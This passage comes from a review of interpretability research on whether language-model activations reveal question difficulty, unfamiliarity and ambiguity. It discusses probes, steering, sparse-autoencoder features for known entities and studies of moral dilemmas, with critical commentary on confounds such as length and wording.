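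After Masoomi and colleagues removed the answers that reached the limit, gaps of 53 to 119 dimensions remained, but the other answers could still differ in length. The first 20% of each answer gave AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.95, but 20% of a long answer contains more tokens than 20% of a short one. Comparing the first 100 tokens of every answer would remove this difference. Comparing the results with a predictor that used only the number of tokens would show how much effective dimension adds.

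Most of the extra directions also contribute little to the variance. Hard problems exceeded easy ones by 52 to 129 dimensions on the original measure, but by only 2.5 to 5.4 on the participation ratio, another count of dimensions that gives more weight to directions with high variance.

*Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) confirms that longer answers distort measures of this kind, but reports that a relationship with difficulty remains after correcting for length. Its experiments cover competitive programming, mathematics and Boolean satisfiability, which asks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. On harder programming problems, reasoning models took more direct paths, with less variation in how sharply the paths bent. The difference from models without reasoning training was weaker in mathematics and satisfiability. These results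 are better evidence than the uncorrected dimensions that something besides length changes, though what changes depends on the task and the model's training.

Masoomi and colleagues also predicted whether an answer would be correct, using seven other features of the path. These included the path's average position, its first and latest states, and how far it moves at each token. Predictions from the first 20% of an answer had AUROCs of 0.88, 0.77 and 0.88 for the three models, in order of size. Results from the first 64 tokens were comparable, which suggests that length matters less here.

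However, the predictor may partly be detecting which problems are hard. Given how many easy and hard problems each model solved, predicting success from a problem's level alone would give AUROCs of 0.78, 0.84 and 0.80. For the 1.5B model, the level predicts success better than the early path does. Testing the predictor on only the hard problems would show whether it can distinguish successful attempts from failed ones.

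### Sparser and lower-dimensional

Jin and colleagues found that harder questions concentrate a model's activation, while Masoomi and colleagues found that they spread it over more directions. The first study measured the sparsity of one state before the answer begins, and the second measured effective dimension, which describes the variation among hundreds of states during the answer. The findings are compatible because a model could start from a sparse state and then move in many directions. Together, the studies don't show that hard questions compress or expand a model's activity overall.

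The two kinds of dimension can also differ. *The Geometry of Thought* (Anderson, 2026) compared a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to one with 70 billion. For written reasoning about law, the number of directions needed to cover 95% of the variance fell from 501 in the smaller model to 274 in the larger one. For science it barely changed (237 and 235), and for mathematics it was 501 in both. The intrinsic dimension stayed at about 20 to 25 throughout. This is a single-author paper from a company, and the repeated value of 501 looks more like a ceiling in the calculation than three independent results. Still, it illustrates how a set of states can extend in hundreds of directions while having few degrees of freedom locally.

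Intrinsic dimension also changes from layer to layer on ordinary questions. Joshi and colleagues measured it in 28 models answering multiple-choice questions. It rose through the early layers, peaked and then fell, and in most models the peak came close to the layer where a confident answer first became readable. This compression in the upper layers is a normal part of choosing an answer, so finding it on hard questions wouldn't show that the model processes them differently.

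When comparing easy and hard question sets, the sets also have to be equally varied. In *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models*, Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026) divided a set of general-knowledge questions into 13 types and added them one at a time. The intrinsic dimension of the models' states rose as the mixture grew. Olympiad problems from several branches of mathematics could therefore produce states with a higher intrinsic dimension than sums like 27 + 15 do, just because the problems are more varied.

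## Can activations show that a question is unfamiliar to the model?

Activations can show, better than chance, whether a model will be able to recall facts about a name, and in some models they affect whether the model answers or declines. It is much less certain that they show whether a whole question is unfamiliar. In most experiments, the unfamiliar questions are also ones the model fails to answer correctly, or they are of a different type from the familiar ones, so failure or question type could explain a difference in activations.

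### New wording, new facts and new combinations

A direct measure of novelty would compare a question with the model's training data, which most developers keep secret. Even when the data are open, a search for exact text misses paraphrases. A question can also be new in one way and familiar in others:

| What is new | Example | What stays familiar |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | The murg sum | The arithmetic |
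| Facts | Who sings a song that came out last week? | The form of the question |
| Numbers | The olympiad problem with totals of 192, 288 and 432 | The method |
| Combination of steps | How many letters are there in the name of the capital of Illinois? | Each step |

The totals in the altered olympiad problem are twice the original ones, so the answer is 128 instead of 64. A model that had memorised the original answer would get it wrong.

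Researchers who can't search the training data often treat a fact as unfamiliar if the model gets it wrong or if it dates from after training ended. But a wrong answer can also mean that the model failed to learn a fact that was in its data. Dates are more reliable, although questions about recent events often mention the year, and a probe could learn to detect the year instead of unfamiliarity.

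### Surprisal

The simplest measure of unfamiliar text is surprisal, which requires only the model's output probabilities. For a token x it is

surprisal(x) = −log₂ p(x, given the preceding text)

A token with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. The surprisal of a text is the sum of its tokens' surprisals.

Suppose the murg sum began with "A box" instead of "A plonvet". If the model gave "box" a probability of 1/64, the word's surprisal would be 6 bits. If "plonvet" consisted of three tokens with probabilities of 1/1,024, 1/256 and 1/64, its surprisal would be 10 + 8 + 6 = 24 bits. With these invented probabilities, the strange word adds 18 bits of surprisal without changing the arithmetic.

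The altered olympiad problem shows the opposite. The old answer no longer works, but unless the model has memorised the original word for word, 192 may be about as predictable as 96, so the surprisal would hardly change. High surprisal therefore indicates unusual wording, whether or not the problem is new.

The surprisal of a model's own answer is a weak guide too. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) measured the average surprisal of the tokens Qwen3-1.7B wrote in response to factual questions. It was about 0.14 bits for correct answers and 0.22 bits for the rest, with a large overlap. Surprisal could also be very low when the model said it didn't know an answer, because such statements are fluent and formulaic.

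### Recognising a name

Hidden states hold a more specific signal about whether a name is familiar to the model. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked two Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong.

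The researchers then looked for differences in the hidden state at the last token of the name. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn to rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is called a feature, and a feature is active when its weight in the sum is above zero. To find features that detect known entities, they calculated

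separation = (share of known entities with the feature active) − (share of unknown entities with the feature active)

A feature that is active on 90% of known entities and 10% of unknown ones scores 0.8. The researchers took each feature's lowest score across the four types of entity and chose the feature for which this was highest, so it had to work for songs as well as cities. They found a feature for unknown entities in the same way, with the sign of the score reversed. The best features were in the middle layers.

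In the 2-billion-parameter model, the "known" feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and the "unknown" feature was active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". Most readers would take "Joordan" for a misspelling, so a small change in wording can apparently activate the "unknown" feature even if the fact is familiar.

The labels also record what each model could recall, which is closer to how difficult a question is for the model than to how new it is. Ferrando and colleagues therefore tested the features on 283 song titles from after the models' training cutoff. The "unknown" features were active more often on these titles and the "known" features less often, which is consistent with the features responding to whether a name is familiar. Some titles may still have overlapped with text in the training data.

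Interventions suggest that the models use these features. Increasing the "unknown" feature made the chat version of the smaller model decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and could also make it decline a question about a famous basketball player. Increasing the "known" feature had a smaller effect on refusals, but it led the model to invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist.

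These pushes were about twice as long as the hidden states, so they might produce effects that never occur in normal use. In a test that avoids this problem, the researchers edited the model's weights so that no layer could write along the "unknown" direction, and refusals fell sharply. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

The features also influence how the models look up facts. Certain attention heads move information from a name to the end of the prompt, where the model begins its answer, and they normally attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Increasing the "unknown" feature reduced this attention even for well-known names. For names, there is evidence for the strongest of the four claims about different processing. The model carries information about whether it can recall an entity, and changing that information changes both its processing and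 its answer.

### A default refusal

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues on Anthropic's interpretability team (2025) found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. They used circuit tracing, which estimates how a model's features influence one another and the output. In their account, the model declines by default when asked about something unfamiliar, and features for known entities suppress this default.

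IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* reports that Claude at first declined to answer when asked about Michael Batkin, a made-up person, but began to make things up about him when researchers activated features that suggest familiarity. Suppression of the refusal can also go wrong without any intervention, because recognising a name is different from recognising a question. A model may recognise a name but not know the particular fact, and the recognition alone can be enough to switch off the refusal.

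### Old facts that the model fails to recall

Kazei tested this mechanism on facts that a model had probably encountered but couldn't recall. Of the 784 questions, which cover science, history, culture and cinema, 143 are about well-known facts, 153 are about obscure facts from before the training cutoff, and 488 are about later events. One of the obscure facts is who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony.

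Qwen3-1.7B answered about two-thirds of the obscure questions incorrectly and didn't decline any of them. All 147 of its refusals were for questions about later events, nearly all of which mention a year. The model evidently declines when a question looks recent, and not simply because it lacks the answer. (It also graded its own answers, but a separate grader with web search largely agreed with it.)

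Even so, the hidden states contained information beyond the date. A probe at the last prompt token distinguished upcoming refusals from wrong answers with an accuracy 7.4 percentage points above that of the best of four predictors based on the question's words, year and category. The advantage was 16.3 points for Gemma 2 2B but only 2.2 points for Llama 3.2 3B, which is within the noise.

Predicting whether the answer would be correct was harder. For Qwen3-1.7B, the probe beat the text-based predictors by 2.4 points over all questions but trailed them by 2.5 points on the obscure ones. On two other sets of trivia questions, the corresponding probe for the Llama model was 21 to 25 points ahead. How well activations reveal a gap in knowledge seems to vary widely between models.

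Kazei also steered Qwen3-1.7B along three directions that should make it decline to answer. Each direction turned most of the model's wrong answers into text that opened like a refusal, but only about a third of these became complete refusals. Forcing the model to begin with the same opening words, without steering its hidden states, produced complete refusals at the same rate. Steering the opposite way mostly turned refusals into wrong answers and left correct answers intact.

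The directions therefore seem to control how the reply begins rather than what the model can recall. This is a reason to give the attention results of Ferrando and colleagues more weight than their refusal rates. The experiments also suggest that models can have opposite defaults. Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to decline to answer unless something suppresses the refusal. Kazei found no single feature in Qwen3-1.7B that produces invented answers, and suggests that this model attempts an answer by default.

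### Counting facts in the training data

A few developers publish their training data, so researchers can count how often a fact occurs there. Merullo, Smith and colleagues did this for two OLMo models and GPT-J in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025). They searched about two trillion tokens of OLMo's data for over 10,000 names and counted how often the two halves of a fact, such as "France" and "Paris", occurred in the same stretch of text.

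They then measured how simply each model computes a type of fact. For "Miles Davis plays the", let s be the hidden state for "Miles Davis" in a middle layer, and o the final hidden state from which the model predicts "trumpet". Many layers lie between the two, but for some relations one linear formula approximates the whole computation:

o ≈ Ws + b

The researchers estimated the matrix W and the vector b from eight examples and used the same W and b for every musician. They tested the formula by using it to edit the state for one musician so that the model would name another musician's instrument. The relation's causality score is the share of these edits that succeeded.

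This score was higher for relations whose facts were more frequent in training, and its correlation with the average number of joint occurrences was 0.82. Scores were consistently above 0.9 once that average passed about 1,000 in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in OLMo-1B, whether the model reached it early or late in training. Models therefore tend to represent familiar kinds of fact with a simpler internal structure.

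Frequency isn't the only influence, and a model can answer questions about rare facts without this structure. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, although a star and its constellation appeared together only about 21 times on average. The causality score for that relation was 44%.

Merullo and colleagues also tried to estimate from a model how often an answer occurred in its training data. A predictor fitted on OLMo and applied to GPT-J was correct to within a factor of ten in 65% of cases, compared with 42% when it used only the model's accuracy and the probability it gave to the correct answer, and 31% for guessing the average. The activations therefore contain information about frequency that is mostly missing from the probability of the correct answer.

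The trace is too coarse to show whether a single question is unfamiliar. "Princess Diana" occurs 27,094 times in GPT-J's training data, but the predictor estimated 5,826 when the question was about Prince William's mother and 131 when it was about Prince Harry's. Predictions of how often a fact's subject and answer occurred together were barely better than guessing the average. The method also requires the correct answer and several examples of the same relation, so it couldn't flag an arbitrary new question as unfamiliar.

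### Seen and unseen facts

*LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses OLMo 2, another family of models with open training data, to compare facts the models had seen with facts they couldn't have seen, about events after their release in March 2025. It also compares questions about frequent entities with questions about entities that appear exactly once in the data.

The 7-billion-parameter model correctly answered 87% of four-option questions about frequent entities and 54% of those about rare ones. A linear probe that predicted whether the model's answer was correct did about equally well on both, scoring 82 and 84 out of 100. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model stores rare facts that it fails to express. But the probe predicts only whether the answer is right, so it could succeed by detecting that the model is guessing, even if the hidden states don't contain the missing fact.

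The probe scores were lower on unseen facts. For the largest model, they were 71 and 78 on two sets of seen facts and about 51 on two unseen sets, which is close to guessing. This may mean that the activations become uninformative when facts are unfamiliar.

However, the researchers had filtered the unseen questions by posing each one in open-ended form to three models, 11 times per model, and dropping it if any answer was correct. On the questions that remained, a correct choice among four options was probably often a lucky guess, which no probe can predict.

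Neither comparison tests whether activations reveal how often a fact appeared in the training data. To test this, researchers would need to train a probe to predict that frequency, using common and rare facts that the model answers equally well. Jin and colleagues had some control over exposure in their toy models, but found only a slight difference in sparsity.

### One direction for recall and reasoning

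A model could answer a familiar question from memory and work out the answer to an unfamiliar one. If these were distinct processes, a direction in the model's activations that separates them might show whether a question is unfamiliar. *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Hong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) looked for such a direction in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2, Mistral and OLMo 2 models with seven to nine billion parameters.

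At each layer, the researchers averaged the hidden states at the last token of the reasoning questions, subtracted the corresponding average for recall questions, and called the difference r. The reasoning questions came from GSM8K and its multilingual version, and the recall questions came from sets of factual questions in English and Chinese. For MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects, GPT-4o rated how much reasoning each question needed on a scale from 0 to 1, and the researchers divided the questions at 0.5.

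In all eight models, the activations for most reasoning questions pointed towards r and those for most recall questions pointed away from it, especially in the middle layers. This separation held for multiple-choice and open-ended formats, for subjects as different as physics and history, and across languages. A question's position along r also correlated with GPT-4o's ratings (Spearman correlations of 0.84 in Llama and 0.75 in Mistral). Programming tasks, which need both recall and reasoning, fell near the boundary between the two groups.

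Hong and colleagues then steered the base models along r for reasoning questions and against it for recall questions, tuning the strength on separate examples. Accuracy rose in nearly every case. It rose by 0.8 to 4.1 percentage points on GSM8K, and Gemma's accuracy on the reasoning part of MMLU-Pro rose from 29.2% to 44.7%. Comparing these gains with those from equally well-tuned random directions would show how much they depend on r.

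A further test used 184 questions that Llama had answered incorrectly and whose position along r disagreed with GPT-4o's rating. Steering them to the other side raised accuracy from 0 to 21%. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Llama had failed every question in the set, so accuracy could not have fallen.

### Novelty or type of question?

The direction most likely marks the type of question. Hong and colleagues grouped questions by whether they call for reasoning or recall, so the routine sum and the murg sum should both fall on the reasoning side, though one is more familiar than the other. A question about an unknown singer should fall on the recall side even though the model has never encountered her name.

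It is also unclear how much of the separation depends on vocabulary. Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, compared 200 mathematics problems with 200 factual questions of similar length in Qwen3-0.6B. One direction in the hidden states separated them perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00. Weighted word counts reached 0.99, so using the hidden states improved the separation very little. Reinforcement learning on mathematics also changed the direction considerably. The directions before and after training had an average cosine similarity of about 0.45, although each separated the questions perfectly in its own model. A direction extracted from one version of a model may therefore not work in the next.

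*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reaches a stronger conclusion about three types of reasoning (deduction, induction and finding the best explanation), each taken from a different benchmark. Probes on Qwen3-14B identified the type with 100% accuracy, but accuracy fell to chance after the researchers removed information about the benchmark, the number of answer options and the length of the response.

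But in this design the benchmark and the type of reasoning share a label, so removing one also removes the other. The probe would fall to chance even if the model represented reasoning types perfectly. Such data therefore can't show whether the probe relied on format alone. Steering between the types restored accuracy in 40% of cases, compared with 32% for random directions, but the difference was not significant.

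Other work has found that activations carry information beyond the wording. Choo and colleagues tested their probes for the kind of help a request needs on 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probes got all three properties right for 60% of these requests, compared with 36% to 39% for three text-based predictors. Misleading wording still made the probes much less accurate than they were on ordinary requests. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) reports that probes identify reasoning operations better than word counts do in three models, and that the same word is represented differently in different operations. These findings support the idea that models internally represent what a task involves, but they don't concern how familiar the task is.

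### Changing the numbers in a familiar problem

Changing the details of a known problem keeps its type the same, but a memorised answer no longer helps. GSM-Symbolic turns each of 100 GSM8K problems into a template and generates 50 versions with different numbers and other details. When Hong and colleagues steered their models against r, accuracy fell more on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K, where weak steering against r slightly raised it. They suggest that the models had seen GSM8K in training and partly answered it from memory.

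This is the closest their study comes to testing novelty. The alternative is that GSM-Symbolic is simply harder for these models, so that any disturbance does more damage. Ye and colleagues' results for OLMo 2 models trained with reinforcement learning make this plausible:

| Problems | In the training data? | Accuracy, 7B | Accuracy, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, training set | Yes | 80.2% | 90.1% |
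| MetaMath, filtered | Yes | 66.6% | 72.0% |
| GSM8K, test set | No | 74.3% | 87.6% |
| GSM-Symbolic | No | 65.7% | 83.4% |

Both models did worse on GSM-Symbolic than on the GSM8K test set. Neither set was in the training data, so memorised answers can't explain the gap. Both models also did worse on the MetaMath problems they were trained on than on the unseen GSM8K problems, so a model can find familiar problems harder than unfamiliar ones.

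These accuracies don't show whether the hidden states differ between seen and altered problems. Researchers could test this directly with OLMo 2. They could pair each GSM8K training problem with an altered version, keep only the pairs in which the model solves both versions equally often, and check whether a probe can identify the training problem in pairs that weren't used to train the probe. A text-only predictor would have to fail at the same task, since the original numbers may be rounder or more natural than the altered ones.

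Even a positive result would apply only to new numbers, because the templates in GSM-Symbolic keep the steps of each problem the same. They can't show how a model handles familiar steps in a new combination.

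## Do questions without a settled answer look different inside the model?

Some do. Probes on a model's activations can usually separate ambiguous questions from clear ones, although differences in the questions' length and wording may explain much of this. There is hardly any direct evidence on questions like the clinic question, where several considerations conflict. The closest study trained probes to tell moral dilemmas from neutral sentences, which is much easier than telling a dilemma from a question with an obvious answer.

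### Four reasons for having no settled answer

| Reason | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | Who was the president in 1989? | Naming the country |
| Chance, or a fact that nobody can find out | Will the next toss of this coin be heads? | Nothing available when someone asks |
| Disagreement between people | Which flavour of ice cream is best? | Nothing, even if each person is certain |
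| Conflict between considerations | Should a nurse break the rules to spare a dying patient pain? | A judgement about which consideration matters more |

Disagreement between people and conflict within a person often occur together, but either can occur alone. People disagree about ice cream without feeling torn, and everyone who thinks about the nurse might feel torn in the same way.

The clinic question has all four problems. "Prevention" could mean vaccinations or safer roads, nobody knows how many emergencies the town will have next year, and residents would disagree with each other, and each might feel torn. A finding about any one of the four problems covers only part of the question.

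### Uncertainty that more knowledge would remove

Researchers usually divide uncertainty into two kinds. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, so a better model or more data can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty can't be reduced this way. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with two unfinished sentences about Vänern, a Swedish lake. "Vänern is the largest lake in" has essentially one correct continuation, so a model's uncertainty about it is epistemic. "Vänern is" has many good continuations, so some uncertainty would remain even if the model had more knowledge of geography.

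A model's output probabilities don't show which kind of uncertainty it has. Their entropy is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

A model that gives Sweden and Norway a probability of 1/2 each on a factual question has an entropy of 1 bit over its answers. The entropy is the same when it gives heads and tails a probability of 1/2 each on a coin toss, but learning more could improve only the prediction about the countries.

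Ahdritz and his co-authors tested whether a model's activations distinguish missing knowledge from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from unpredictability in the text itself. Nobody knows the true probabilities of the next token in ordinary text, so they used a larger model's predictions as a substitute. They counted a small model's uncertainty about a token as missing knowledge if the larger model was almost certain, and as roughly aleatoric if the larger model was also uncertain. They then trained linear probes to predict this label from the small model's hidden states alone.

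The two models tend to be uncertain about the same tokens, so a probe could do well just by detecting the small model's entropy. To prevent this, the researchers compared only tokens for which that entropy was between 2 and 3 bits, equivalent to a choice among four to eight equally likely tokens. They also made sure that each preceding token occurred equally often in both groups.

With LLaMA 7B as the small model, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.94 when the larger model had 30 billion parameters and 0.93 when it had 65 billion. Using the small model's entropy instead gave only 0.54. Probes trained on Wikipedia articles also scored 0.79 to 0.88 on code, parliamentary proceedings and question-and-answer forums, so they weren't relying only on patterns specific to Wikipedia. Scores were lower with a pair of Pythia models, especially on code (0.67).

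These results leave out the intermediate cases, in which the large model was somewhat uncertain. Including them reduced the accuracy of the 7B–65B probe from about 85% to about 75%. The aleatoric group also contains facts that neither model knew.

In a second test, which used no probe, Ahdritz and colleagues put a possible continuation into the prompt as a hint and checked whether the model copied it. They expected a model to copy the hint more readily when it lacked the relevant fact. The test predicted the larger model's confidence with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.71 for LLaMA 7B, but did little better than chance for the Pythia models.

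The bigger problem here is that most of the openness in ordinary text is in the phrasing. After "Vänern is", a writer describing the lake might continue with "a", "the" or "located" and go on to state the same uncontroversial facts. A probe that detects several acceptable next tokens has therefore not detected a question without a settled answer.

### Ambiguity in one to three neurons

Researchers can study ambiguity by comparing an ambiguous question with a clearer version of it. *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) uses two datasets that allow this comparison. AmbigQA pairs questions that have several plausible readings with rewrites that each specify one reading. SituatedQA contains questions whose answers depend on a time or place, such as a question about the president in 1989, which becomes clearer with "in Russia" added.

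The researchers trained linear probes to distinguish ambiguous questions from clear ones, using hidden states from layer 14 of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, averaged over all of a question's tokens. They trained the probes on 400 questions of each kind and tested them on 1,000 of each. The probes were 91% to 97% accurate. Prompting the models to identify ambiguity, or comparing the entropy of their predictions before and after a clarification, was 47% to 62% accurate. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

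Next, the researchers looked for the neurons responsible, using "neuron" to mean a single coordinate of the hidden state. They ranked the coordinates by their weight in the probe, added random noise to the highest-ranked ones, and measured how far the probe's accuracy fell. One coordinate stood out in Mistral, one in Gemma and three in Llama, and they were the same for both datasets. Probes that used only these coordinates still reached 89% to 97% accuracy. They also worked well when trained on one dataset and tested on the other.

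I doubt that a single coordinate represents ambiguity in general. The clear questions contain extra words, and averaging over tokens can turn a coordinate into a measure of length. Suppose a coordinate is 300 at the first token and almost 0 at every other token. Its average is about 37.5 for a question with eight tokens and about 25 for one with twelve. A probe could separate short questions from long ones using this average alone.

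Coordinates like this do exist. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports enormous values in a few fixed coordinates, often at the first token. In one of the models tested, these were coordinates 2070 and 3398. *House of Cards* (2024) reports that a start-of-text marker at the beginning of a prompt triggers such values in Mistral 7B. The only coordinate Zhang and colleagues single out in Mistral is 2070.

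This is a conjecture, and the matching number could be a coincidence, because coordinate numbering is arbitrary across unrelated models. But Zhang and colleagues report no length baseline that would rule the conjecture out. They did find that probes restricted to these coordinates label ordinary trivia questions as clear 89% to 98% of the time, but a measure of length could do the same if trivia questions tend to be long and detailed.

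The researchers also steered the models on 500 ambiguous questions that each model had answered directly, changing only the selected coordinates. Gemma and Mistral then declined to answer or asked for clarification in 12% to 24% of cases, and Llama did so in about half. Changing every coordinate raised these rates to between 54% and 93%. Steering the other way turned 17% to 56% of abstentions into direct answers.

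So the selected coordinates affect the output, but perhaps not because they represent ambiguity. When the researchers steered Gemma on a question about Iraq's current prime minister, it replied that it had no access to real-time information, which is unrelated to whether the question is clear. The steering direction came from comparing ambiguous questions the models declined to answer with clear ones they answered, so it may largely represent declining. Kazei's steering of Qwen3-1.7B had a similar effect on how replies began.

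### Clear and vague medical questions

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Ambiguity*, made their own pairs of clear and ambiguous questions from three sets of medical questions. They used a language model such as GPT-4o to make each clear question vaguer by leaving out clinical details, replacing specific descriptions with general ones or introducing mild contradictions. People who checked the rewrites agreed more than 95% of the time that the questions were fluent, on topic and ambiguous.

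The researchers trained probes on the hidden state at the last prompt token, so there was no averaging over tokens that could reveal the length. The table shows AUROCs for one of the three sets. The first column of scores uses the probability the model assigned to its answer, and the second uses a confidence score it gave when asked.

| Model | Probability of the answer | Asking the model | Probe |
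|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.56 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B | 0.63 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| BioMistral-7B | 0.59 | 0.76 | 1.00 |

Several other measures based on the models' outputs, including how much repeated answers varied in meaning, also did little better than guessing in most cases. Probes trained on one set of questions and tested on another scored between 0.86 and almost 1. A model's activations can therefore clearly separate two groups of questions even when its answers look about equally confident for both.

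Scores this close to perfect suggest that the two groups are easy to tell apart from surface features of the text. The vague versions have lost details, which probably makes most of them shorter. A language model also wrote all of the vague versions, while the clear ones come from existing medical datasets, so a probe could learn to recognise a style. The probes needed only 64 training examples to beat the other methods. The main comparison includes no predictor based on the text alone. It would also help to see how a probe scores clear questions that the same language model has reworded without removing details.

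Liu and colleagues then simulated a system that asks for clarification by replacing each question the probe flagged as vague with the clear original. This raised Qwen's accuracy on the set in the table from 49% to 59%. The missing details evidently affected the answers, but as with Lugoloobi and colleagues' router, the improvement doesn't show that the model itself uses the signal.

Both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B. Probe accuracy levelled off before layer 5 in the study by Zhang and colleagues, while the medical probes worked best between layers 28 and 32. This difference is a reason not to assume that both studies found the same representation of ambiguity, although the medical peak may be slight and the researchers read the hidden states in different ways. Testing each probe on the other study's questions would be a simple check.

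Liu and colleagues call the uncertainty they measure aleatoric, because no medical knowledge could reveal what the user left out. But the user could remove this uncertainty by adding one sentence, unlike the uncertainty in a coin toss. The term fits a conflict of values even less well. It implies a true distribution of answers, such as half heads and half tails. For the clinic question, there is no obvious sense in which "emergency care" is the true answer 60% of the time. One could use the share of people who would choose it, but that measures disagreement.

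### Predicting how people's answers will differ

In *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty*, Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of human uncertainty in models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. Their probes used 421 general-knowledge questions, each with four possible answers, that older adults had answered in an earlier study. For every question, the data include the share of people who chose each answer and the average response time.

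The researchers measured disagreement as the entropy of these shares divided by its maximum. The result is 1 if every answer gets 25% of the votes, 0.5 if two answers get 50% each, and 0 if everyone chooses the same answer. They then trained linear probes on the last prompt token's hidden state to predict this number and the response time.

In Gemma 2 9B, the predicted and actual entropies had a correlation of about 0.6 at the best layer, compared with 0.32 for the best measure based on the model's output probabilities. Across nearly all the models, entropy was easier to predict than response time. The correlation for entropy also tended to rise from the middle layers onwards, while the correlation for response time stayed fairly flat. Moore and colleagues suggest that models represent the uncertainty of a group differently from that of an individual.

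The probe did better than output probabilities partly because it was trained on the human data and the other measures weren't. The two figures also come from different kinds of correlation. More importantly, all 421 questions have a correct answer. People gave different answers because some of them didn't know it, so high entropy roughly means that people found the question hard. The result is closer to the earlier finding that activations encode human difficulty than to evidence about disagreement.

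The same paper also uses ProtoQA, which would have been a more informative dataset for probing, but the researchers didn't train probes on it. It contains 8,724 questions in the style of the game show *Family Feud*, which ask for opinions or preferences, with about 89 respondents per question. For example, one asks for something that might protect you from the sun at the beach. The models' output probabilities tracked human disagreement consistently but very weakly. Probes trained on ProtoQA still wouldn't have tested disagreements over principle, because people can give different answers, such as sunscreen or an umbrella, without disputing anyone else's.

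### Probes for moral dilemmas

Moral dilemmas are closer to the clinic question. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, began with six concerns from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account of moral judgement: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. For each of the 15 possible pairs, he used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to generate 20 short scenarios in which the two concerns conflict, and matched each scenario with a neutral sentence. In an example that sets care against authority, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony.

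For each pair of concerns, Reblitz-Richardson trained a linear probe at every layer of OLMo-2 1B, a small open-weight model, to tell the dilemmas from the neutral sentences. The best layers reached an average accuracy of 94.2%. Each type of dilemma had only about four test examples, and he picked the best of 16 layers by their test scores, so he treats the figure as a sign that the dilemmas are easy to detect rather than as a precise estimate.

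The comparison with neutral text is a more basic limitation. Unlike a neutral sentence, a scenario about a nurse and a dying patient is moral, emotional and dramatic. A probe could detect any of these qualities without detecting a conflict between two concerns. The scenario also describes what the nurse has already done, so the model has no decision to make.

The second part of the study asks how a dilemma's direction relates to the directions for its two concerns. Here a direction is a probe's list of weights, scaled to length 1. Two directions span a plane, and the measure is the share of the dilemma's direction that lies in it:

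S = (length of the dilemma direction's projection onto the plane)²

S is 1 if the dilemma's direction is entirely a mixture of its two concerns, and 0 if it is unrelated to both. S averaged 0.118 at the best layers, compared with 0.044 when calculated with two concerns that weren't part of the dilemma. Dilemmas that shared a concern also had more similar directions than those that shared none. The model's activations therefore reflect, at least to some degree, which moral concerns a scenario involves.

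Reblitz-Richardson explains the remaining 88% of the variance in two ways. The abstract describes most of the variance as specific to the conflict and concludes that the model represents "moral tension itself, not a pre-resolved judgment". Elsewhere the paper attributes the remainder to differences in style, because the single-concern examples are plain statements and the dilemmas are little stories. The measurements don't separate these explanations. Part of the remainder must also be noise, because Reblitz-Richardson estimated each dilemma direction from 16 training pairs in a 2,048-dimensional space, and almost all of the error in such an estimate falls outside any given plane.

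Stories in which the two concerns agree would make a better comparison. For example, the nurse could give a dying patient a painkiller that the protocol allows, which satisfies both care and authority. If a probe could distinguish these stories from the dilemmas, including for concerns that weren't in its training data, there would be much stronger evidence that the model represents conflict.

### Who gets the kidney?

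*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 2024 and 2025 on choices between two patients who needed the same kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependants. Across 14 such choices, 17% of human responses went against the majority. For the models, which each went through the series 60 times, the share was between 0.2% and 6%. These low shares suggest that the models rarely hesitated, whereas one might expect hesitation if they processed dilemmas in a special way.

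The models rarely expressed indecision, even when they had the option of flipping a coin. Replacing this option with "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" changed the results somewhat for a few models, but indecision remained rare. In scenarios designed to be controversial, many models consistently chose the patient most people did not choose.

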